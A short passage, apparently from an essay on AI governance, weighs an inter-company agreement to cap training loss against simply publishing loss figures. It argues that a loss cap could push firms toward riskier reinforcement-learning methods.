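The agreement among companies may not have the fewest drawbacks of the three proposals, although it appears to. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, a limit on loss alone could push companies towards more dangerous methods while they truthfully reported staying within it. Publishing the loss figures carries less of that risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now done it. Other companies could do the same without waiting for an agreed limit.
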